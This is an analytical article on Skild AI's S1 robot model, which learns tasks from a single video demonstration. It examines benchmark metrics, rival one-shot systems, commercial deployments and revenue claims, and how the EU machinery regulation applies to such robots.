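In S1's training data, a demonstration is the only indication of what the robot should do. The network receives the demonstration and the robot's current observations, and learns to predict the robot's actions. The demonstration may show a different room or body, or be filmed from a different angle, so copying positions from it would fail. To predict well, the network has to infer the demonstrator's goal, which objects in the two scenes correspond, and how much of the task the robot has completed.

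A network won't learn to follow the video if it can guess the task without it. Suppose every training episode with a kettle and a mug shows someone making tea. The network can learn to make tea whenever it detects a kettle, and ignore the demonstration. If the same kettle appears equally often in episodes of filling it, emptying it, watering a plant and making tea, a network that ignores the video will pick the right task only a quarter of the time. This is why Skild AI credits the diversity of its tasks with producing in-context learning. The variety of bodies in LocoFormer's training had a similar effect.

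Skild has not published S1's training method in detail, but a Chinese group has described a comparable model in *Entangle* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The group trained a world-action model on 21,300 pairs, each with a human video and a robot recording. For about three-quarters of the pairs, they made the human video by using video generators to replace the robot's arms in the recording with human ones.

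They also tested a version trained without video. On seven unseen tasks in simulation, it succeeded 46 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for the full model. It did slightly better than the full model at putting bread in a basket (93 percent against 90) but far worse at stacking three blocks (2 percent against 70). Success at an unseen task is therefore weak evidence that a model used the video, because the scene alone can make the task fairly obvious, as with bread beside a basket.

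Even a model that uses the video to identify the task may ignore how the person did it. Xiang and colleagues added a second training error to prevent this:

L = −log [ exp(−d(Â, A₁)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(−d(Â, Aⱼ)/τ) ]

Here Â is the predicted movement and A₁ is the recorded movement that matches the video. The sum covers A₁ and other recordings of the same task, d is the mean squared distance between two movements, and τ sets how strongly that distance affects the error. Suppose one recording passes an obstacle on the left and another on the right, with d = 4 between them and τ = 1. If the video shows the left-hand route, a prediction that matches it exactly has an error of 0.02. A prediction halfway between the routes, which would make the robot hit the obstacle, has an error of 0.69.

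On six unseen tasks with a real robot, the full model averaged 83.5 points out of 100. Without this error term, it averaged 64.7, and its score on the obstacle task fell from 62 to 20. When the researchers paired each robot recording with a different performance of the same task, the average fell to 41.3. This result raises doubts about Skild's approach, which trains on demonstrations that may not match the robot's scene. Skild has far more data, which may make close matching unnecessary, but it hasn't published a test of this.

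### Eleven minutes to pot a plant

Skild AI published a timeline for the plant-potting test:

- **8:54 p.m.** Soil, a pot, a watering can and a plant arrived at the office.
- **9:16 p.m.** After moving furniture and arranging the scene, staff started recording.
- **9:22 p.m.** They had one video of a person potting the plant, filmed from a head camera.
- **9:27 p.m.** The robot started work.

Skild counts 11 minutes from the start of recording to the robot's first movement. That excludes the 22 minutes of preparation, which any method would need, and the time the robot took to do the job. The usual alternative is hours of teleoperation followed by a training run, so Skild's method is much faster even with the preparation included. But the timeline covers a single evening, and Skild doesn't report how often S1 succeeds at potting a plant.

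### Video prompts against written ones

To compare video prompts with language prompts, Skild AI trained policies of each kind on 1,000 to 100,000 hours of its data. At each data size, the two policies had the same data, computing and design, except for the component that takes in the prompt. Skild then tested them on tasks from the training data and on unseen tasks. The table shows average success per step.

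| Tasks | Training data | Video prompt | Written prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen | 1,000 hours | 43% | 53% |
| Seen | 100,000 hours | 96% | 89% |
| Unseen | 100,000 hours | 66% | 9% |

The middle row comes from *Skild AI S1* (Kira, 2026), a post on a software vendor's blog. The post also gives the length of the test tasks as four to eight minutes.

With little data, the video-prompted policy did worse on seen tasks. A video contains far more detail than a sentence, most of it irrelevant, and a network trained on few examples can learn to rely on the wrong details. This result applies only to seen tasks, although some press accounts, including van Weelie (2026), in *Skild AI launches S1*, present the 43 and 53 percent as the low end of the curve for unseen tasks.

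With more data, video prompts overtook written ones on seen tasks and did far better on unseen ones. Skild gives two reasons for the gap on unseen tasks. A policy that has never flipped anything has no movement to associate with the word "flip", whereas a video shows the movement. A video also shows how to combine familiar actions in a new order, which a short instruction may not be able to describe.

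The gap of 57 percentage points is too large to be due to chance. Even if Skild had graded only 30 independent steps for each policy, the standard error of the difference would be about 10 points. The 9 percent score also suggests that the task couldn't be guessed from the objects in the scene, since a policy that could do so should have scored much higher.

It is less certain how much of the gap comes from video, because Skild doesn't specify what the written prompts contained. A single sentence such as "pot the plant" gives little guidance for a job of several minutes. A fairer comparison would give the text-prompted model a new instruction for each step, such as "dig a hole in the soil", from a person or a language model. π0.5, which Kareer and colleagues used in their household tests, already generates such instructions for itself. Skild also doesn't specify whether the demonstrations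 in this study were human videos or robot recordings, which would be much easier to follow.

Skild then post-trained the language-prompted policy on the unseen tasks, using between 1 and 2,000 teleoperated demonstrations. It estimates that this policy needed about 380 demonstrations to match the 66 percent that the other policy reached with one demonstration in its prompt. Collecting those 380 would take 50 to 100 hours, according to Mossalgue in *Skild’s S1 aims to cut robot training time with a single video*. The post-trained policy reached 86 percent with 2,000 demonstrations, which would take about 260 to 530 hours to collect at the same rate.

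van Weelie lists what Skild has left unpublished, including the number of trials, error bars, the size of the model and the robots it used for the tests. Skild hasn't named the tasks in its test suites either, so the four tasks in its videos may or may not be among them.

### What 66 percent measures

Skild AI calculates the 66 percent by grading each step separately and averaging the results, so it isn't the share of jobs that S1 finishes. When the robot fails at a step, a person fixes the problem so that it can attempt the next one. This is a reasonable way to compare two policies, because otherwise a robot that dropped the plant at the start couldn't attempt the later steps. But a customer wants to know how often the robot pots the plant without help, and Skild hasn't published that.

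If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, and nobody helps, a robot finishes a job of *n* steps with probability pⁿ. For 20 steps at 66 percent each, that is 0.66²⁰ ≈ 0.00025, or about once in 4,000 attempts. To finish half the time, the robot needs p = 0.5^(1/20), or about 97 percent per step.

| Success per step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% (unseen tasks, one video) | 13% | 1.6% | 0.02% |
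| 86% (after 2,000 demonstrations) | 47% | 22% | 5% |
| 96% (seen tasks, one video) | 82% | 66% | 44% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

These numbers are only a guide. Skild reports that S1 often tries again after a mistake. If a robot could try each step up to three times, with a 66 percent chance of success each time, and failures did no harm, it would complete 96 percent of steps and 45 percent of 20-step jobs. However, Skild's 66 percent may already include steps that S1 got right on a second attempt. Some failures also rule out another attempt, such as dropping a pancake on the floor.

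Steps also differ in difficulty. If S1 always completed the same 13 steps of a 20-step job and always failed the other seven, it would average 65 percent and never finish. If it did two-thirds of its jobs perfectly and failed every step of the rest, it would average about the same but finish two-thirds of its jobs. The true completion rate could therefore be anywhere from zero to about 66 percent, or higher if Skild counted steps as failures that the robot later corrected by itself. For jobs with dozens of steps, it is probably much closer to zero.

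The help may also have raised the score, because after a person intervenes, the next step begins from a tidy scene. A robot working alone has to continue from whatever it left behind, such as a plant leaning against the rim of the pot.

Failures add up quickly in a task with several parts, as an academic test with a real robot arm shows. In *Exploring the Limits of Vision-Language-Action Manipulation in Cross-task Generalization*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues gave the robot an unfamiliar three-part job: stack some cups, put the stack on a plate and place a mango on top. Of 20 attempts, 8 completed the first part, 5 the second and 1 the third. Among the attempts that reached each part, the success rates were 40, 62.5 and 20 percent, an average of 41 percent, but the robot finished the whole job only 5 percent of the time.

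### When the kitchen doesn't match the video

A demonstration filmed in one kitchen is most useful if the robot can follow it in another. Skild AI tested this at five levels of difficulty:

| Level | Change |
|---|---|
| L1 | None |
| L2 | All objects shifted by 15 cm and turned by 30° |
| L3 | All objects shifted by 30 cm and turned by 45° |
| L4 | Different objects with the same uses, at heights about 15 cm different |
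| L5 | A layout in which half the actions need the opposite arm |

In the first test, Skild took one familiar task that its training data covered narrowly and moved the scene further and further from that data. At L5, the language-prompted policy lost up to three times as much performance as the video-prompted one. Skild says this is because a user can show the robot a plan that suits the new layout. The video in this test presumably showed such a plan, so the result is good evidence that a fresh demonstration helps, but not that an old one can be reused.

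The second test kept the training conditions fixed and changed the scene relative to the video. S1 handled moved objects and even different ones, but did much worse at L5, where the layout calls for the other arm than the one used in the video. For example, if a woman in the video pours with her right hand but only the robot's left arm can reach the teapot, S1 will probably do poorly. A user can solve this by filming another video, but someone has to notice the mismatch first.

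Skild writes that S1 treats a demonstration as a description of the goal rather than a path to copy. In Skild's examples, S1 watered a plant with a cup because the watering can used in the video wasn't available. After a video of someone filling a glass with juice, it topped up its own glass, which was already nearly full. It also handled an egg with more control than the demonstrator, who had dropped it too soon. But the L5 result suggests that S1 copies more of the demonstrator's plan than Skild's description implies, since using the other arm doesn't change the goal.

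Copying the demonstration can also conflict with achieving its goal. Xiang and colleagues had their robot watch a person lift a cloth, swing it in a circle and toss it. The version trained to stay close to the video copied the circling better than the version without that training, but only the second version tossed the cloth. In another test, with nothing on the table, their robot made the motions of passing a pen from one gripper to the other and putting it in a holder. This shows that it was following the video, but a kitchen robot ought to stop if the kettle it needs is missing.

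### What was new about the unseen tasks?

An unseen task can consist mostly of familiar movements. Potting a plant includes picking things up, putting them down and pouring, which S1 presumably learned from other tasks. Skild AI identifies only a few behaviours as completely new: digging into soil, pressing a filter into a funnel and flipping a pancake. Otherwise, S1 combined known actions in an order it hadn't practised, which is useful but easier than learning a new movement.

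The pancake flip is Skild's best evidence that S1 can learn a new movement from a video. Deepak Pathak told Wessling that the team was so suspicious of the flip that they searched "all of our millions of hours of data" for any kind of flip. They found none, and Pathak concluded that S1 had learned it from how the spatula moved in the video.

The search makes simple memorization unlikely, but it doesn't show that the movement was new. To flip a pancake, a robot slides a flat tool under it, lifts it and rolls its wrist. A robot that has emptied a dustpan or tipped food from a scoop has made a similar movement. A search for flipping could easily miss those examples, and Skild hasn't described how it searched.

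In January, Skild said it had pretrained on billions of internet videos of people doing things, and a collection that large would almost certainly include pancakes. So either S1 didn't train on those videos or the search didn't cover them. If S1 did train on them, it may have had many chances to learn what a flip looks like, though not how to perform one with a gripper.

Zhou and colleagues built a benchmark that separates these degrees of novelty. They trained models on 18 simulated tasks and tested them on 23 others, of which 13 shared some objects or motions with the training tasks and 10 shared neither. π0 succeeded 21.7 percent of the time on the tasks with some overlap and 12 percent on those with none. Their own method, which gives a language model written records of related tasks, succeeded 37.6 and 20.3 percent of the time.

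Even those averages overstate how broadly the models succeed. On the tasks without overlap, about four-fifths of π0's successes came from one task involving a USB device, at which it succeeded 97 percent of the time. It never succeeded at five of the other nine. S1's 66 percent could also come from uneven results, and a score for each task would show whether it does. The benchmark dates from 2025 and its models are older than S1, so it is more useful for defining "unseen" than for judging what robots can do now.

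### Other robots that learn from one example

Skild acknowledges that others have taught robots from a single demonstration, but says the tasks were mostly short or already in the training data. This fairly describes its two closest rivals.

Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, also from August 2026, describes a model that learns from demonstrations lasting 3 to 12 seconds. The model averaged 59 percent success on ten short tasks, such as opening a jar, working a zip and taking money out of a wallet. Unlike S1's score, this one measures success on whole tasks, but each task is only about as long as one step of a Skild task.

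The prompts are also easier to follow than a video. Most came from a person using hand-held grippers and include the grippers' movements as well as pictures, so the model receives actions it can nearly repeat. Generalist reports that a robot could sometimes copy a person's bare hands, but gives no success rate.

GEN-1.5 can learn from demonstrations even though Generalist didn't train it to. The ability appeared when the company pretrained the model on continuous stretches of people working. One possible explanation the company offers is that physical work is repetitive. Someone packing boxes does nearly the same thing every few seconds, so a model with 30 seconds of memory can predict how the next box will be packed from how the last one was. A demonstration in the prompt then serves the same purpose as the previous box. If that is right, Skild's training format may be unnecessary for short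 tasks, though it may still be needed for long ones, since a video of several minutes wouldn't fit in GEN-1.5's memory.

Generalist also updated the model's weights ten times, using five minutes of data for each task. This raised the average from 59 to 83 percent and changed the weights by less than 0.15 percent. The company compares this to "reminding the model of something it nearly knows". That is a more modest description than learning a new skill, and it may well fit S1 too.

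Generalist checked for novelty in a similar way to Pathak. After brief training on sweeping a block into a bowl with a brush, its model used a banana as a brush, and used a dustpan to scoop up the block and tip it into the bowl. The company searched written descriptions of 1.9 million scenes from its data and found nothing very similar.

Jiang, Chebotar and colleagues (2026), in *RoboTTT*, a project led by NVIDIA, tackled the problem of memory. Part of their policy is a small network *f* whose "fast weights" W change while the robot works:

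Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ − η ∇‖f(kₜ) − vₜ‖²

At each time step, the policy computes a key kₜ and a value vₜ from the robot's current input, and one small training step of size η makes *f* better at returning that value for that key. The policy can later query *f* to retrieve what it stored. These training steps change some weights during the job, unlike in S1, but those weights start from the same values each time and the rest of the network stays fixed. The memory stays the same size, so the robot doesn't slow down as the record gets longer. Jiang and colleagues trained the policy on stretches of up to 8,000 time steps, or more than four minutes.

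In one test of learning from video, a person assembled an electronic circuit by hand in front of the robot, which then had to build the same one. The robot succeeded completely in 6 of 10 attempts, while a version with a different type of memory never succeeded. The test circuits were "unseen" only in a narrow sense, because the robot had trained on 20 other arrangements of the same parts, with 5 to 20 human videos of each. The movements were already familiar, so the robot only needed the video to learn which parts to use and in what order.

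Written instructions worked about as well for this purpose, and the robot built 13 of 20 circuits when the text specified the arrangement. Video has no obvious advantage when a sentence can list the parts, so Skild's large gap between video and language probably depends on tasks that are hard to describe in words, or on instructions that left too much out.

The circuit test also shows that a robot can finish most attempts with a middling average score. The robot earned 65 percent of the available points, almost the same as S1's score per step, and finished 60 percent of the circuits, so its failures must have been concentrated in a few attempts. But a circuit takes only about a minute. On a five-minute assembly with ten stages, the same type of model finished 2 of 10 attempts, even after training on five hours of robot data for that task. S1 would probably not do much better on a longer job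 that it had only seen in a video.

Two other projects report encouraging results with single human videos. *HOST* (2026) describes a system that estimates how far the robot has progressed through the demonstrated task, predicts what its cameras should show next and derives actions from that prediction. The system learns a skill in 29 seconds on average and succeeds 62 percent of the time, more often than a comparison model fine-tuned on 50 robot demonstrations per task. In *In-Context Robot Learning with VLM Agents* (2026), a general vision-language model proposes actions, and a separate controller checks and executes them. Human videos improved the results, and adding recorded actions helped further on contact-sensitive tasks, as expected if video doesn't capture forces.

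| System | Length of task | What was new | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skild AI's S1 | 4 to 8 minutes | The task | Average per step, with human help | 66% |
| Generalist AI's GEN-1.5 | Seconds | The task, though not checked for every motion | Whole task | 59% |
| Jiang and colleagues' RoboTTT | About 1 minute | The arrangement of parts | Whole task | 6 of 10 |
| Xiang and colleagues' Entangle | Not stated | The task | Points for goal and method | 83.5 of 100 |

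The results in the last column are not comparable with one another. S1 attempts by far the longest unfamiliar tasks, but its score is the only one that depends on human intervention. RoboTTT has the clearest evidence of a robot completing a multi-step task from a human video without help, though the robot already knew other versions of the task.

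## What the deployments show

A robot that gets two-thirds of the steps right in an unfamiliar job isn't ready to sell, so for paid work Skild trains its model further on each new task. The last of its six premises is that this work will improve the shared model and make the next robot easier to deploy.

### A specialist for every customer

Robots need data to improve, but only capable robots can go out and collect it. Skild AI's *The Reindustrial Revolution* (2026), a March post, calls this a catch-22. Skild plans to start in factories, where conditions vary little, then move to hospitals and hotels, and eventually to homes.

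Skild AI's *The Hidden Pillar of Robotics* gave a fuller version of the argument in September, in response to the objection that a deployed robot repeats one task all day, so its recordings are too narrow to improve a general model. Skild accepts that if a robot already opens a certain bottle cap reliably, thousands more recordings of the same movement will teach it very little. But they may still be useful to a general model that is mediocre at opening bottles and at everything else. Skild therefore sends copies of the general model to many sites, trains each copy until it is good at its own job, and adds the data from all of them to the general model's training. The next copy should then need less training of its own.

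For this to work, customers have to let the data leave their sites, and data from one job has to help with others. Each installation also has to be worth more to Skild, in revenue and data together, than it costs.

### Sixty paying customers

In January, Skild AI reported that its "live revenue" had grown from zero to about $30 million in a few months of 2025. On 10 September 2026, it announced that it had more than 60 paying customers and had reached an annual revenue run rate of $100 million ten months after its first commercial deployment. Popa (2026) reports in *Skild AI hit $100M in run-rate revenue selling robots a brain* that the software runs on hundreds of robots and that Skild had eight customers earlier in the year.

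Run-rate revenue is the revenue from a recent period scaled up to a full year. A company that took in $8.3 million last month has a run rate of about $100 million, even if it earned far less over the past twelve months. Skild also uses the term ARR, which usually means annual recurring revenue and leaves out one-off payments. Skild hasn't published how it calculated its figure.

The $30 million was probably a run rate as well. Counting back ten months from the September announcement gives early November 2025. If Skild had earned $30 million between then and the end of the year, its run rate would already have been over $200 million. However, Popa writes that Skild's president, Abhinav Gupta, gave the figure as 2025 revenue, and Tutova (2026), in *The "GPT moment" for robots is already here*, treats it as revenue from less than six months. The figure could be revenue if Skild was paid for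 earlier work that it doesn't count as commercial deployment.

If "hundreds" means 200 to 1,000 robots, each brings in $100,000 to $500,000 a year. Two full-time workers at $20 an hour would cost about $80,000 a year, so customers are probably paying for engineering, installation and perhaps hardware as well as software.

Very little of this revenue can come from learning tasks from a single video. Skild released S1 only in August, and Gupta expects customers to be able to install it in 2027 (Crow, 2026, *Skild AI plans 2027 rollout for S1 general-purpose robot brain*). In September, Skild was still "working towards" using S1 to make wire harnesses at Sumitomo Wiring Systems, and its work with Mitsui in commercial kitchens was a pilot.

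Two deals could bring Skild many more robots. In March, it announced partnerships with ABB Robotics, Universal Robots and Mobile Industrial Robots to build its model into their products. On 15 April, it bought the robotics division of Zebra Technologies, formerly Fetch Robotics, which makes warehouse robots. *Skild AI acquires Zebra’s robotics automation business* (Evertiq, 2026) reports that Zebra received cash and a stake in Skild. Zebra had been looking to sell or close the division since December, according to Culverhouse's *Skild AI acquires Zebra Technologies’ robotics business segment* (2026).

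Fetch products accounted for 4 percent of Skild's revenue in September, so the purchase doesn't explain much of the revenue growth. It may explain more of the growth in customers, because Skild doesn't say whether its 60 customers include those it acquired with Fetch.

### Whose data is it?

In January, Skild AI wrote that each deployment contributes to the flywheel. NVIDIA wrote more cautiously in September that experience from deployments can inform the broader model "where customer agreements permit". Neither company has published what share of customers allow this.

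Some customers have good reasons to refuse to share their data. A camera above an assembly line may record a product that isn't on sale yet, and a manufacturer that has spent years refining a process may not want its data to improve a model that competitors can also buy. The partnerships with robot makers may complicate consent, since the factory that buys an ABB arm would presumably have to agree too.

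Even so, Skild could collect a lot of data. If it had 500 robots each working 2,000 hours a year, and half of its customers shared their data, it would receive 500,000 hours a year. Generalist collects about as much by sending out wearable devices, but has to pay for it, whereas Skild's customers pay Skild.

Lack of variety is a bigger problem. If each of 60 customers used robots for ten different tasks, the data would cover 600 tasks, while the human video in *EgoScale* covered about 6,000. Ma and colleagues found that extra robot data helped little with new tasks, and they attributed this to repetition. Robots in paid work probably repeat the same tasks even more than robots in a laboratory.

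The Fetch purchase shows how narrow such data can be. Skild AI (2026) justified it partly by the diverse data it would bring, but said in the same announcement that conventional warehouse automation mostly handles navigation and routing, while people still move objects between containers. Recordings of robots driving around a warehouse would do little to teach a model to pick things up, at least until Skild gives those robots handling work.

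A robot also produces less useful data as it improves. Its mistakes show what the model still has to learn, and a robot that fails once in a hundred attempts records 99 near-identical successes for every failure. Skild says the general model can learn from those successes too. The company could test this by training the general model with and without deployment data, then measuring how much extra training each version needs at a new customer's site, but it hasn't published such a comparison.

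### Two arms and sixteen screws

Skild's best-documented installation is at Foxconn's plant in Houston, which builds server racks for NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. In March, the companies described it as an early commercial deployment, according to Reuters' *Skild AI, Nvidia deploy robot brain on Blackwell assembly lines* (2026). Two robot arms fit a busbar, a metal bar that distributes power, and then a part called a limit block. They fasten 16 screws one after another and then remove the limit block. People were doing this job at the time of the announcement.

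Skild fine-tuned its model for the station with a small amount of robot data, which it says didn't have to come from a real robot. A single network controls the whole several-minute job, using its memory of what it has done so far. In Skild's video, the arms adjust their aim when something disturbs the parts. Such corrections are hard to program by hand, so the station is a good demonstration of learned control.

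The only published success rates come from remarks Gupta made at a conference in September. He told Crow that the earlier model took three days of data collection to reach 95 percent accuracy at "the NVIDIA factory", while S1 took three hours, and that accuracy had since risen to 98.9 percent. He was presumably talking about this cell, but he didn't define accuracy.

The definition of the success rate matters a great deal because the job has 19 operations: placing two parts, fastening 16 screws and removing the block. If 98.9 percent is the success rate for each operation, and failures are independent, the robot completes 0.989¹⁹ ≈ 81 percent of units without a mistake. The figures in the table are based on an assumed five minutes per unit, or 96 units in an eight-hour shift.

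| Accuracy | Failed units per shift, if it counts whole units | Failed units per shift, if it counts single operations |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 60 |
| 98.9% | 1 | 18 |

One failure a shift would be a minor nuisance, but 18 would require somebody to stay near the robot all day, unless it could correct most of its own mistakes.

Skild argues that a robot with 99.9 percent accuracy is useless if it is ten times too slow, because the slowest station sets the pace of the line. But neither Skild nor NVIDIA has published the Houston cell's cycle time, the number of units it has built, or how often people step in. In September, NVIDIA still called the busbar job a "demonstrated workflow". Skild also warns that on video, a robot that succeeds 10 percent of the time can look exactly like one that succeeds 99 percent of the time, a warning that also applies to its own video of the cell.

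Even a perfect record in Houston would be weak evidence that Skild's model is general, because the arms, the parts and the order of the steps stay the same, and *FACTR 2* showed that a policy can learn fiddly assembly without any pretraining in how to move. Foxconn also has its own robots for this kind of work. *Foxconn’s Humanoid Push Will Start Small in Houston, Engineer Says* (Tuddenham and Sahota, 2026) reports that the company planned to put fewer than ten humanoids on a server line at the same site, after showing one fastening screws at a trade fair.

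A general model should make it easier to switch a robot to a new job. Skild says the work in Houston changes with every product cycle, so the next server design will be a good test of this. The drop from three days of data to three hours is relevant evidence, but both figures seem to come from the same factory. If S1's training data included recordings from the earlier attempt, it had already been trained on the job. Even S1 needed three hours of data, far more than a single video demonstration, to work at this standard.

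Data collection is also only part of the work of an installation. When Skild taught its model to cook eggs, the first egg took a week, and making the robot reliable with different eggs and kitchen setups took another two months. If S1 had cut the first week to a few minutes but left the two months unchanged, it would have saved only about a tenth of the time. Skild hasn't published what an installation costs, so outsiders can't tell whether the flywheel pays for itself yet.

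### A machine with no defined task

Somebody has to establish that a robot is safe before it starts work, which is much easier if they know what it will do. In the European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) will set the rules from 20 January 2027, when it replaces the machinery directive. It defines machinery as linked parts joined "for a specific application". The manufacturer has to state the machine's intended use, identify the hazards, estimate how likely and how severe they are, and remove or reduce them.

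This is manageable for the Houston cell, where the manufacturer can list every part and tool, but much harder for a robot that takes on whatever job a customer films. For example, carrying a bowl of boiling water takes almost the same movement as carrying a bowl of cold water, but the boiling water can scald somebody.

The regulation requires an outside body to assess machine-learning systems with "self-evolving behaviour" only if they ensure a safety function, such as stopping the arm when a person comes too close. This is narrower than Popa suggests in describing S1 as the case the regulation was written around. A manufacturer could use a conventional scanner and fixed limits on speed and force for the safety function, and have S1 work within those limits. S1 would then not need an outside assessment.

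Other requirements would still apply, including that the control system of a self-evolving machine must not make it act "beyond its defined task and movement space". Engineers can enforce a movement space with a fence or joint limits. The defined task is harder to enforce, because a definition broad enough to be useful, such as "handling kitchen objects", covers knives and hot pans as well as cups, all of which the manufacturer has to assess.

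The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so it isn't clear whether S1 counts. S1's weights stay fixed while it works, which suggests that it doesn't. But after the sale, a new video changes what the robot does, and the regulation's introduction describes advanced machines that can "learn to perform new actions".

A new task could also make the customer responsible for safety. Under the regulation, anyone who makes a "substantial modification" to a machine, physically or digitally, has to assess it again. A modification is substantial if the manufacturer didn't foresee it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and it requires certain new protective measures. If a café owner shows a robot a video of someone slicing lemons, the knife is a new hazard. If the robot then needs a new guard and a change to its safety controls, the owner might have to reassess it.

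The flywheel raises a similar problem, since each improved model changes how robots already in use behave. Manufacturers are supposed to include planned software updates in their original risk assessment. Skild can plan an update, but it can't predict every way retraining will change the robot's movements.

Testing each new task would remove much of the advantage of learning from video. To be 95 percent confident that a robot does something dangerous in fewer than one run in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 runs without a dangerous event. At five minutes each, those runs take 250 hours, while Skild needed 11 minutes to film the plant-potting task and start the robot. In a fenced cell, a separate safety system with a scanner and a speed limit makes most of this testing unnecessary, but such a system can't stop a robot in a café from handing somebody a cup that is too hot.

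The European Union hasn't finished writing its rules for AI in machinery. In July 2026, it moved machines out of the AI Act's main high-risk requirements and told the European Commission to add equivalent ones to the machinery regulation by 2 August 2028. These will cover AI that serves as a safety component and high-risk AI systems that are themselves machines. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), the regulation has no harmonised standards for AI yet, but manufacturers may use standards written for the AI Act in the meantime. A company that wants to sell a robot running S1 in Europe in 2027 will therefore have to meet the general safety requirements without an agreed way to test a machine that learns new tasks.
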